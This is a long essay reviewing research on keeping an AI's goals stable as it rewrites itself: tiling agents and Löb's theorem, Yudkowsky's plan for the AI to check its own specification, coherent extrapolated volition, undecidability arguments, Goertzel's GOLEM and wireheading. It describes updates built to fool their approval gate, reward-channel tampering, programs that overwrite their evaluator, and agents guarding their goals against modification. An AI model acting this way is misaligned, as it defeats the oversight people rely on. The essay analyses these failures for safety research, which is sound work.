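2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of a morning action and a noon action.
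3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action followed by whatever the agent's rule picks at noon.

So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent only has to know that it will follow its usual rule at noon, not what it will do.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. It assumes that the agent expects at least as much from its noon choice as it would if it had already found the best action. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also assumed that the agent's choices do not need coordinating. An agent might get $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, with its memory of the first press wiped. It may press red both times because it expects to press red the other time, and it would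 then have a reason to rewire itself. Finally, they assumed that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and does not bring about further modifications.

The theorem also leaves out the main reason for a seed AI to modify itself, which is to make the same decisions with less computing. If utility depends only on behaviour, such a rewrite has no value in this model, though Yudkowsky and Dai argued about this case in 2004. The theorem excludes only a strict preference for a modification, so an agent that is indifferent to the modification may still make it.

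*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a later attempt to remove the assumption about the noon choice. If the agent overlooks at most ε of the value of its best choice, then its preference for rewiring itself is also at most ε, so the error doesn't grow through the proof. Under several further assumptions, the paper then shows that the average error tends to zero for agents that learn from experience. One version of this result requires the agent to try every relevant combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

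A low average rate of mistakes doesn't make repeated self-modification safe. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the first million steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, or one per thousand steps, and this average keeps falling towards zero. But the number of mistakes keeps growing, and a single one may be enough for a catastrophe. The agent also can't safely learn which actions are catastrophic by trying every action infinitely often.

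*Working through a small tiling result* returns to proofs. Payor's example is a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. It should say yes to the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. The obvious design accepts Y if the theory T proves that every chain starting with Y always takes the chocolate. This program cannot prove itself acceptable, because T cannot prove that whatever it proves is true.

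Payor changed the definition of a good program. Program X is good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good. Payor's program accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. Proving that the program meets the second condition is therefore trivial, because it only requires showing that whenever T proves Y good, T proves Y good. So the program can accept a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same, without descending to weaker systems. The program shows only that a proof will exist for each successor it accepts, not that the proofs will be correct.

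People must still trust T to conclude that every later program takes the chocolate, much as they must trust Milawa's first checker. Payor acknowledged that the method is also fragile. The program rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because it cannot get from that proof to a proof of goodness itself. Payor credited the basic idea to a forum comment from about 13 years earlier.

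Payor's definition works because every program has to take the chocolate at once. It fails the button test when adapted to a goal that can wait. Under the adapted definition, a program is good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves to be good. Let L be a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. Then L is good exactly if T proves that L is good. T can prove this equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves that L is good, and the agent can approve a successor that puts off pressing the button forever. T's conclusion is true, because the adapted definition doesn't require that the button ever be pressed.

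### The obstacle in 2026

Not everyone accepts that these results remove the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as ruling out full certification of a successor with a new structure, and describes probabilistic reflection as a partial solution. The paper proposes that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period. It argues that the main thing a self-improving AI lacks is an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself.

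Moser and colleagues identified a separate obstacle, which using probabilities does not remove. They considered a gate, meaning any automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They constructed an update that calculates whether the gate will accept it and performs badly if so and well if not, so either decision is wrong. Letting the gate make random choices does not solve the problem. If such a gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every update, a program that makes no random choices could work through all the gate's possible choices, take the majority verdict and be right every time, which is impossible. Unlike the Löbian obstacle, this one arises only if an update can predict the gate, but an AI that writes its own updates and has access to its own code might well be able to make that prediction.

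### Whether the model matters for real systems

When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, he said its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why anyone should then study it. The commenter argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions according to which adjustments win more games, and that a paper on keeping Chinese GDP from falling would probably do little for AI safety. If there were ten billion equally plausible models of AI, as the commenter thought there might be, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. The commenter thought it better to improve people's reasoning and concern for the world, and to work on safety once it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

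Yudkowsky answered that research on a difficult question has to start somewhere, and that a precise failure shows what people do not yet understand. He would have welcomed the paper on economies if it had shown how one economy could build another while keeping a fixed set of basic values behind its prices. His example of a useful failure was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build it, but critics could state exactly what was wrong with it, for instance that it might seize control of its own reward signal. He thought a list of five important properties that tiling agents lack would likewise be significant progress.

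He also compared the model to perfect chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is far from building Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't even describe the infinite player would be too confused about chess to build a real chess program. The warning is fair, but the infinite player searches every line of play to the end, which real programs can approximate, and no tiling result has yet given AI builders a comparable procedure. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems had a long way to go before they could offer significant practical advice.

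The commenter was right about the form self-improving systems would take. In current practice, according to Moser and colleagues, an AI agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or a newly trained version of itself, and a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer decides whether to accept it. None of these checks requires a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. They avoid the obstacle by allowing some risk of error at each modification, the risk Yudkowsky wanted proof to remove.

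Fallenstein and Soares defended logic more narrowly. They agreed that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but thought it a natural one for reasoning about source code, and expected self-improving AIs to use it whenever they needed very high confidence in a successor. They also expected similar difficulties to arise outside formal proof, as the procrastination paradox already had. Another commenter argued in 2013, without mentioning proof, that a capable agent already needs some grounds for trusting its future self, because it gathers information in the expectation that its future self will use it to make better decisions. The alternative is to build in a fixed rule that information is good, which the agent would follow even where the rule was wrong.

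None of the repairs checks whether the goal is good. Demski distinguished an AI's trust in its successors from people's justified trust in an AI, and thought researchers might completely solve the tiling problem for logical induction without learning much about the second kind of trust.

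## The 2005 plan to have the AI check its own specification

An AI could have excellent reasons to trust its successors and still pass a bad goal on to all of them. On 21 January 2005, three months after the SL4 argument about proof checkers, Yudkowsky sent the list a short message, *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), that tried to address this problem too. He proposed that the AI should prove that it keeps its goal and also check whether that goal is the one its programmers meant to give it.

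### Friendliness as an invariant

Yudkowsky called a model technical if it puts nearly all its probability on a small set of outcomes. "It will rain between noon and one" is a sharper prediction than "the weather may change tomorrow", which fits almost anything that happens. He wanted an accurate model of the AI that put essentially all its probability on Friendly outcomes. The model could assume the starting code, the starting data, and chips that behave as their designer describes. He added that, strictly, it should also allow for faulty chips, and that no single flipped bit should be able to destroy the system. He had in mind *Nanosystems*, in which Eric Drexler combined the error rates of individual atoms to design a mechanical logic unit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

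He then defined Friendliness as an invariant that one can prove a recursively self-improving optimiser obeys. An optimiser is a program that steers towards outcomes that score well on some measure. Under this definition, the vague question of whether an AI is good becomes the question of whether every version of it has a certain property. Yudkowsky divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
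2. Given one of these invariants, design an optimiser that proves that it follows it.
3. Devise a framework and a formal protocol for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

The optimiser's proof could depend on an assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Yudkowsky also noted that the class of invariants has to be broad enough to express whatever the translation protocol produces. Proofs that cover only statements about the machine's own memory, for instance, cannot guarantee anything about people's welfare.

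Solving only the first two problems would be dangerous. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky had listed several ways to wipe out humanity that he considered easier than building a Friendly AI. One was to find a theory of self-improvement that preserves an invariant with near certainty, without learning how to choose an invariant that does what the programmer thinks it does.

### When the theorem holds and the result is a disaster

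The January message illustrates this danger with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Suppose someone builds a self-improving version that can run on a real computer and proves that it will always maximise its reward channel. The programmers attach a big green button to the machine and press it when they are pleased.

The AI might alter the reward channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which is easy to increase. The counter still fits the formal definition of a reward channel, so the theorem holds, but the button no longer has any effect. Or the channel might stay connected to the button, as Hutter specified. The AI would then rearrange everything within its reach to make it as likely as possible that its reward stays at the maximum, without giving any weight to human lives.

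A greenhouse controller could go wrong in both ways. If its invariant is that the thermometer never reads below freezing, the controller can move the thermometer next to a lamp and let the plants freeze. If the programmers rewrite the invariant to refer to the air around the plants, the controller might seize the town's electricity supply to guard against a one-in-a-billion chance of frost. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of either invariant, even though the first refers to the thermometer rather than the air around the plants and the second leaves out everything else the programmers care about.

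### What the AI would check

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start by verifying its own code against the invariant. This is program verification, made harder by self-modification and Löb's theorem, and he hoped this step could give near certainty.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to check the invariant against what the programmers intended. He thought people could not do this alone, because the link between what a person intends and what that person designs is "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable", like human intelligence itself. A programmer who writes an invariant pictures a good outcome and hopes the formula will produce it. She cannot prove that it will, because her picture is not a formula. She can try to imagine the formula's consequences, but she would be relying on the same imagination she used when she wrote it and overlooked the lamp. Yudkowsky did not want to set an invariant running without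 further checks and trust that what he had typed matched what he hoped for.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to describe the programmers, including their fallible intelligence, as part of the causal process that produces the AI. What they wanted shaped the formula they typed, as well as their notes, arguments and reactions to examples. An AI that understood how people turn wishes into formulas could use all of this to work out whether the programmers had written the wrong formula. The idea develops the 2001 design, in which the AI treated its goals as uncertain beliefs about a target. Yudkowsky now wanted to make it a formal part of the theory, and hoped the AI could verify with, say, 90 per cent probability that the formula matched what the programmers wanted.

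Every version shares the same invariant, so the risk that it is wrong does not grow with the number of modifications. That is why this figure can be so much larger than 10⁻⁶⁴, though a one-in-ten chance of giving a superintelligence the wrong goal is still terrible.

Finally, the AI was to examine the whole process that created it and report "anything that a human being would call a mistake". The greenhouse controller might discover that its programmers interviewed the gardener in July and never asked about frost. The AI would also examine the verification method, so the controller might notice that it had looked for the gardener's intentions only in written notes, although the gardener gave most instructions aloud. Yudkowsky noted that people could examine the process themselves, and asked whether an AI should do less. He admitted that he was still trying to figure out how the AI would check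 intentions.

### Whether the plan is circular

An AI that looks for mistakes needs a standard for what counts as one, and fallible people have to supply it. In December 2005 Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, credited the Institute's newer work with no longer relying on undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". Yet the January message relies on what a human being would call a mistake, without specifying which human being, or after how much thought. One can put the case against the plan as follows:

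1. The programmers may write an invariant that differs from what they meant.
2. They cannot reliably notice this themselves.
3. The AI can notice it only if it has a standard of what counts as a mistake.
4. The same programmers write that standard, or write the program that learns it.
5. The standard may therefore contain a mistake that neither they nor the AI will notice.
6. The AI's approval is therefore worth no more than the programmers' own.

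The green button example establishes premise 1. Premise 2 is true if "reliably" means almost always, but people catch many of their own errors, especially when someone shows them the consequences. A programmer who never thought of the lamp will see what is wrong as soon as the AI describes it. This weakens premise 3, because an AI could search for surprising consequences of the invariant and leave people to judge them. The AI would need only a rough idea of what might surprise people, which is much less than Yudkowsky asked for. But this approach works only if people can understand the consequences and the AI reports them honestly.

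Premise 4 is true, but people often build tools that outperform them. Someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic can build a calculator that doesn't, and can test it on sums worked out in other ways. It is harder to test an AI's judgement of what people meant, because the main evidence is what those people say. If the controller reports that the gardener really wanted a colder greenhouse, and the gardener denies it, the controller may understand the gardener's wishes better than the gardener does, or it may have a bug. People could check the controller's past judgements against cases they are sure about, but its judgement matters most when they are unsure.

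Step 5 follows from the premises, but step 6 does not. Step 6 would follow only if the AI missed every mistake that the programmers missed. Suppose that 1,000 teams each write an invariant and 200 get it wrong. Of the 200 errors, 100 are slips that conflict with the team's own notes, and the other 100 are false assumptions that also appear in the notes and in the AI's standard. Suppose also that the AI never rejects a correct invariant.

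| Check | Wrong invariants that pass | Share of passing invariants that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% |
| Catches 90% of slips and no shared errors | 110 | 12% |
| Catches every slip and no shared errors | 100 | 11% |
| Catches 90% of errors of both kinds | 20 | 2.4% |

The AI's approval has some value even in the second row. But if the AI caught every slip, the result would barely improve, because the shared errors would remain. Reducing those errors requires evidence that does not depend on the team's assumptions, such as other people's judgements or experience with how similar formulas turned out.

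An independent check of this kind could find a reversed sign, a confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit, two conflicting requirements, or a consequence that the programmers would immediately reject. It could not correct a false belief shared by every person and source consulted. It also would not catch a bad intention that the programmers had translated faithfully, which is why Yudkowsky listed "intend something good" as a separate problem. And if the gardener never considered whether to save the orchids or the tomatoes when fuel runs short, no record of the gardener's intentions contains an answer to check against.

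The plan would be circular if the AI judged the invariant by that same invariant. An AI that only wants to maximise its reward channel will find nothing wrong with that goal. So it needs some other reason to look for mistakes and report them, and it must have that reason before anyone has verified its goal. The January message does not explain where the reason would come from. Getting designs from a separate, untrusted AI raises a similar difficulty.

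Having the AI check its verification method with that same method provides little assurance. Suppose the method counts something as a mistake only if somebody complained about it in writing. If nobody complained in writing about this rule, the method passes its own check. A failed check reveals a fault, but a method can also pass because it cannot detect its own faults.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

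Yudkowsky's example of an intention to translate was "implement the collective volition of humankind". He had explained this idea in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. In his main illustration, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and decides to ask for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

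The AI would make a similar extrapolation for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky used three quantities, which he called ad hoc, to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

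Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

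This approach spares the programmers from writing down humanity's values, but they still have to write the procedure that extrapolates them. Yudkowsky saw that calling a procedure a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates volition. He could use that name for a process that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves, and an AI could provably follow that process forever. So the programmers would need a way to check that the procedure extrapolates what they mean by volition, and the January message asked the AI to provide one.

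Hibbard doubted that the extrapolation would give a single answer, because a prediction of the future is a probability distribution over many futures, and people may want different things in each. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by having the AI do nothing where the spread of possible answers was too high. But Hibbard asked what would then prevent somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method, especially as the Institute advised people to keep out of politics.

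Hibbard also asked what would motivate the system while it was learning enough to calculate humanity's volition. The Institute planned to use a "really powerful optimization process" without a mind of its own, and seemed to assume that it could develop without reinforcement learning. Hibbard pointed out that human brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement. His explanation of how intelligence must develop was speculative, but his question about motivation was a good one, because an AI that hasn't yet discovered its final goal must be acting on some other goal, which also needs checking.

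Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky had dismissed AIs that learn from smiles, but expected his own system to recognise human screams. Hibbard asked why only the Institute's AI would be able to recognise emotions. As in the argument about mannequins, Yudkowsky was worried about what the AI would want, not what it could recognise.

Hibbard thought the proposal otherwise resembled his own, which combined the predicted happiness of all humans into one value and gave extra weight to unhappiness. The main difference was that he wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting indefinitely. He objected to calculating a final volition in advance because nothing in history suggests that humanity will reach a final state. Continued interaction would also give people more chances to find errors in the specification, if the AI still accepted corrections.

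He did not think the Institute would get to try any of this. He expected that if a small group came close to real AI, the American government would take over the project and threaten its members with prison for continuing or publicising their work. He compared this to the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who ran into government secrecy rules in 1977 after trying to patent an encryption device.

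Others have objected to the amount of computing required. If ten people each have two options at each of five moments, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible courses of events. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument that coherent extrapolated volition appears to be intractable because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of people and the length of time considered. This growth rules out examining every possibility, but Yudkowsky had conceded that nobody could predict social interaction in detail, and asked only for the predictable parts and an estimate of the spread of outcomes. Nobody has shown how much of the interaction would be predictable.

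### Gödel, Legg and Rice's theorem

Hibbard also raised a mathematical objection to the January plan. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Hibbard thought the Institute had to address this. However, the theorem does not show that "this AI keeps its invariant" is one of those statements, and designers can look for an AI for which they can prove it. Löb's theorem is a more direct obstacle.

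He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human, because a human can see that the system's unprovable Gödel sentence is true. But a human can see this only by assuming the system is consistent. The machine can prove the same thing on the same assumption, so the argument does not show that humans have an advantage.

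In September 2006, Legg argued on his blog that Friendliness was probably unprovable. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Legg wrote that it is hard to define "friendly", to prove that an AI is friendly, and to prove that no one can prove this. He had no formal proof of his claim and regarded the question as open. His intuition, which he thought Goertzel shared, was that it is most likely impossible to prove any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system. He challenged readers to prove otherwise and suggested they start with a completely formal definition of "friendly".

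Legg did prove a related result that year. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that very powerful programs for learning to predict sequences exist but must be complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness limits what mathematics can establish about them. The reason resembles Fidika's argument on SL4. If a formal system could prove that some predictor was extremely powerful, a short program could search through all the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. But a predictor that a short program can print is not complex, so it cannot be that powerful.

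This limits proofs that an AI is capable, but a proof of Friendliness doesn't have to establish how capable the AI is. It can show that whatever the program learns to predict, it uses its predictions to pursue a particular goal. Similarly, someone could prove that a chess program searches for winning moves without proving that it will find them.

The most often repeated version of the objection relies on Rice's theorem. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this kind to conclude that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge explained the argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then does something unsafe. If P is otherwise harmless, the new program is unsafe exactly when P stops. A procedure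 that could tell whether any given program is safe could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

CSER replied, much as Yudkowsky had in 2006, that engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A builder can write a program and its proof of safety together, and a checker can reject any program without a valid proof. The checker will reject some safe programs, but the builder needs only one to pass.

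Melo and colleagues proved in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and they recommended building AIs with guarantees from the start. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024) disputed the broader use of Rice's theorem, finding that it does not in general apply to the traits people want machines to have. Powell pointed out on SL4, in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (2009), that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A finite computer either stops or eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to check in practice.

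Yampolskiy accepted that people could in theory design a particular AI to be safe, but doubted that they would. Of about 10,000 people at a major machine learning conference, perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI. Otherwise, he argued, people would face an arbitrary AI. This is a forecast of who will build AI rather than a limit on what anyone can prove. It also treats every AI built without safety in mind as an arbitrary program. In a dialogue quoted in the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Goertzel had objected to a similar step in the Institute's reasoning, saying that nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

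Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI that writes its own successors, because its builders do not choose those programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) described self-modification as a function Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some further conditions no procedure can decide, for every x, whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concluded that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

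The theorem does not establish this for every individual system. If an AI installs a successor only with a valid proof that the successor is safe, and the axioms are true, its modifications never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's condition is not met. Gumbau Mezquita names restricting the permitted modifications as a remedy, though this loses some generality. Legg's practical doubt remains, because finding such proofs for a very complex program may be too difficult.

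Gumbau Mezquita also considered supervision by other AIs. A supervisor weaker than the AI it watches will miss some violations, and an equally powerful one needs its own supervisor, so any finite series of supervisors ends with one that nobody has certified. Proofs avoid this problem because a small program can check a proof found by a much more powerful one, as Milawa's first checker does. Nobody knows of a comparably small program that can check whether an invariant matches what people meant. Such a checker would have to understand people, and somebody would then have to verify that understanding.

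## GOLEM and keeping the goal-evaluating part fixed

If an AI cannot certify its own goals, its designers can try to stop it from changing the part that evaluates goals. Goertzel proposed this in March 2010. In 2002 he had thought that repeated rewriting was extremely likely to overturn a self-modifying AI's goals. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he called this problem "goal drift" and sketched some mathematics for it. He said he had proved nothing, and he left open how serious the problem was in practice. By 2010 he thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not that hard, as long as a few parts of the AI never changed.

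In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), Goertzel called an AI steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and described a design meant to be steadfast. The title came from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel later called the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It specifies how the parts of an AI fit together, but leaves open what kind of program to use for most of them.

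### The parts and one round of improvement

| Part | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible future worlds, including the AI's own future programs, by how well they fulfil the goal | Fixed, and outside the rest of the system |
| Historical repository | Stores the AI's past states and actions and information about its surroundings | Grows over time |
| Operating program | Decides what the AI does | Replaceable |
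| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a given operating program will lead to a given future world | Replaceable |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on whatever measure it receives | Replaceable |
| Tester | Works out how well a predictor would have done in the past | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Chooses new predictors, searchers and operating programs, and divides computing time among the searches | Fixed |

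Suppose a GOLEM runs the greenhouse for a winter. Its evaluator scores a future 1 if all the plants live, 0.5 if half live and 0 if they all freeze. Goertzel made preserving the architecture part of the goal, so a future in which one of the fixed parts has changed also scores 0.

The metaprogram starts with the predictor. The searcher proposes a new one, and the tester tries both on the last 200 nights in the repository. The old predictor gets the temperature right to within a degree on 150 nights and the new one on 180, so the metaprogram installs the new one. The searcher then proposes two operating programs. Program A closes the vents earlier in the evening. Program B manages the vents even better, but has a bug that would overwrite the evaluator with a routine that gives every future a 1. The predictor estimates where each program would lead, and the evaluator supplies the scores:

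| Operating program | All plants live (1) | Half live (0.5) | All freeze, or a fixed part changes (0) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present program | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Program A | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.93 |
| Program B | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |

The metaprogram installs A and may also replace the searcher, which it judges by the programs the searcher finds. The next round starts with a better predictor and operating program but the same evaluator, tester and metaprogram. Every new operating program therefore has to satisfy the original evaluator, much as every new checker in Milawa has to agree with the first one.

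A Gödel machine would need a proof before installing A, whereas GOLEM can act on an estimate. When a reader asked about the comparison, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible" and said his own design could use ordinary heuristic search. He added that it was unclear how much one would have to assume about the heuristics to prove anything interesting.

### The conjecture

Goertzel conjectured that such a system would keep its architecture while it tried to maximise its score, assuming that the evaluator worked correctly and no one interfered with the hardware. He wrote that he had got partway through a proof before more practical matters distracted him. Four years later, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offered "an informal but careful argument" that the design may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. Goertzel hoped for an AI that was "probably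 beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

It matters whether "no one" in the hardware assumption includes the AI itself, because the operating program controls heaters and vents in the same world as the machine that runs the evaluator. If it does, Goertzel assumed much of what he wanted to prove. If it doesn't, the evaluator is safe only as long as the predictor identifies every program that would damage it. Program B scored 0.02 because the predictor detected the bug. If the predictor had missed it, B might have scored 0.95, and the metaprogram would have installed B instead of A.

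The tester can only check the predictor against the past, so it gives limited grounds for trusting the predictor on whether the evaluator will be overwritten. If nothing overwrote the evaluator on any of the 200 recorded nights, the tester will not lower the score of a predictor that cannot foresee an overwrite. The more a new program differs from its predecessors, the less we can learn about it from the record.

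Making the architecture part of the goal also has a drawback. A commenter under Goertzel's 2008 post argued that any extra goal traded off against helpfulness must lower the expected helpfulness, if only because the AI uses resources to defend its goals. The greenhouse's evaluator would give a 0 to a program that merged the tester with the predictor, even if the merger would save every plant and do no harm. An evaluator that scored only the plants would allow this change, but the fixed parts would then survive only if the predictor's output showed that the plants depended on them.

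### Wireheading

Tim Tyler, commenting on the 2010 post, wrote that the first thing to prove about such a system is that it won't wirehead. An AI wireheads when it raises its score directly instead of doing what the score was supposed to measure. The word refers to experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres kept pressing a lever and refused food. Goertzel answered that GOLEM could wirehead only by modifying its architecture or its evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would also prove that it won't wirehead.

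This covers program B, but there are other ways to get a high score without doing the work. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro discussed one in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot whose goal is a high number in its internal register of wins can increase the number directly, like the machine with the green button. Omohundro thought a goal about what happens in the world avoids the problem.

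GOLEM's evaluator scores future worlds as the predictor describes them, and the tester checks the predictor against sensor records. A predictor can forecast every thermometer reading correctly without distinguishing warm air from a lamp next to the thermometer. The metaprogram might then install a program that moves the thermometer to a lamp, even though every fixed part is intact. In a 2013 survey, Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, although many people believed such machines would choose not to wirehead.

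### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Goertzel recognised that his design moved most of the difficulty into the evaluator. If the evaluator has the same architecture as the AI, it needs an evaluator of its own, which he called the Chinese Grandparent. The series must end with an evaluator of a different kind, such as a person or hard-wired code.

A hard-wired goal evaluator can go out of date. If the gardener replaces the tomatoes with alpine plants that need a cold winter, the old evaluator still gives frost a 0, and the AI keeps heating the greenhouse. Goertzel thought the really hard problem was to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes but preserves the goal's spirit, because that spirit is very subjective.

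One of his suggestions was to let people supply the updates and have a computer combine their wishes. But people who live with a superhuman AI will come to want different things, and he expected such a system to drift unpredictably from the original human goals. Another commenter, Bob Mottram, argued that any goal more elaborate than survival is bound to break down eventually in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run, but thought it might be enough for the arrangement to last while humans gradually became more capable, over a thousand years, for example.

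Even in an unchanging world, improving the searcher makes the evaluator's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose that one program in 10,000 would lead to a disaster that the evaluator wrongly gives the top score. A searcher that examines 100 programs has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A searcher that examines a million will find about 100, and the metaprogram favours them because it looks for the highest score. The assumption that the evaluator works correctly therefore has to hold for every future that a much better searcher might find.

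Some recent designs leave the final decision on some changes to an agent's goals to a person. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an agent with five layers of goals. An "immutable safety constitution" is at the top, followed by the founding mission, the owner's goal, objectives the agent derives from experience, and its current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent can adopt a new objective by itself only if the objective stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, is reversible, has a limit on time or budget, and includes a way to measure success. Changing the mission requires the owner's approval.

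Goertzel stopped relying on fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he wrote that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around its immutable ones. An AI could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change code it cannot change itself. He now wanted an AI that would keep its goals stable because stability was one of its goals.

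### Whether agents guard their goals anyway

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, even without being specially designed to. Like the traffic AI, they would judge any such change by their present goals. He compared this to a person refusing to try crack cocaine even though they might be blissful as an addict.

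Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it now wins 60 per cent of its games, and would win only 5 per cent after the change because it would no longer care how it played. Its decision depends on how its designers made it score the future:

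| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to score later games | Policy it expects to play them | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best according to its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions.

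The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's present policy chooses the best actions, but the agent is about to adopt a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent would then expect a higher score from keeping its present policy, so adopting the new one is not the best action, which contradicts the supposition. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all of them, so the result holds however the agent breaks ties.

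Omohundro had described three exceptions in the 2008 talk. An agent would change its utility function if the function rewarded it for storing a different one. It might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use, to save memory. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and reveal this to its enemies as a deterrent, a case he credited to Carl Shulman. Everitt and colleagues' model excludes all three because its utility functions cannot refer to self-modifications, storing them uses no resources, and the environment cannot respond to the agent's changes to its own code.

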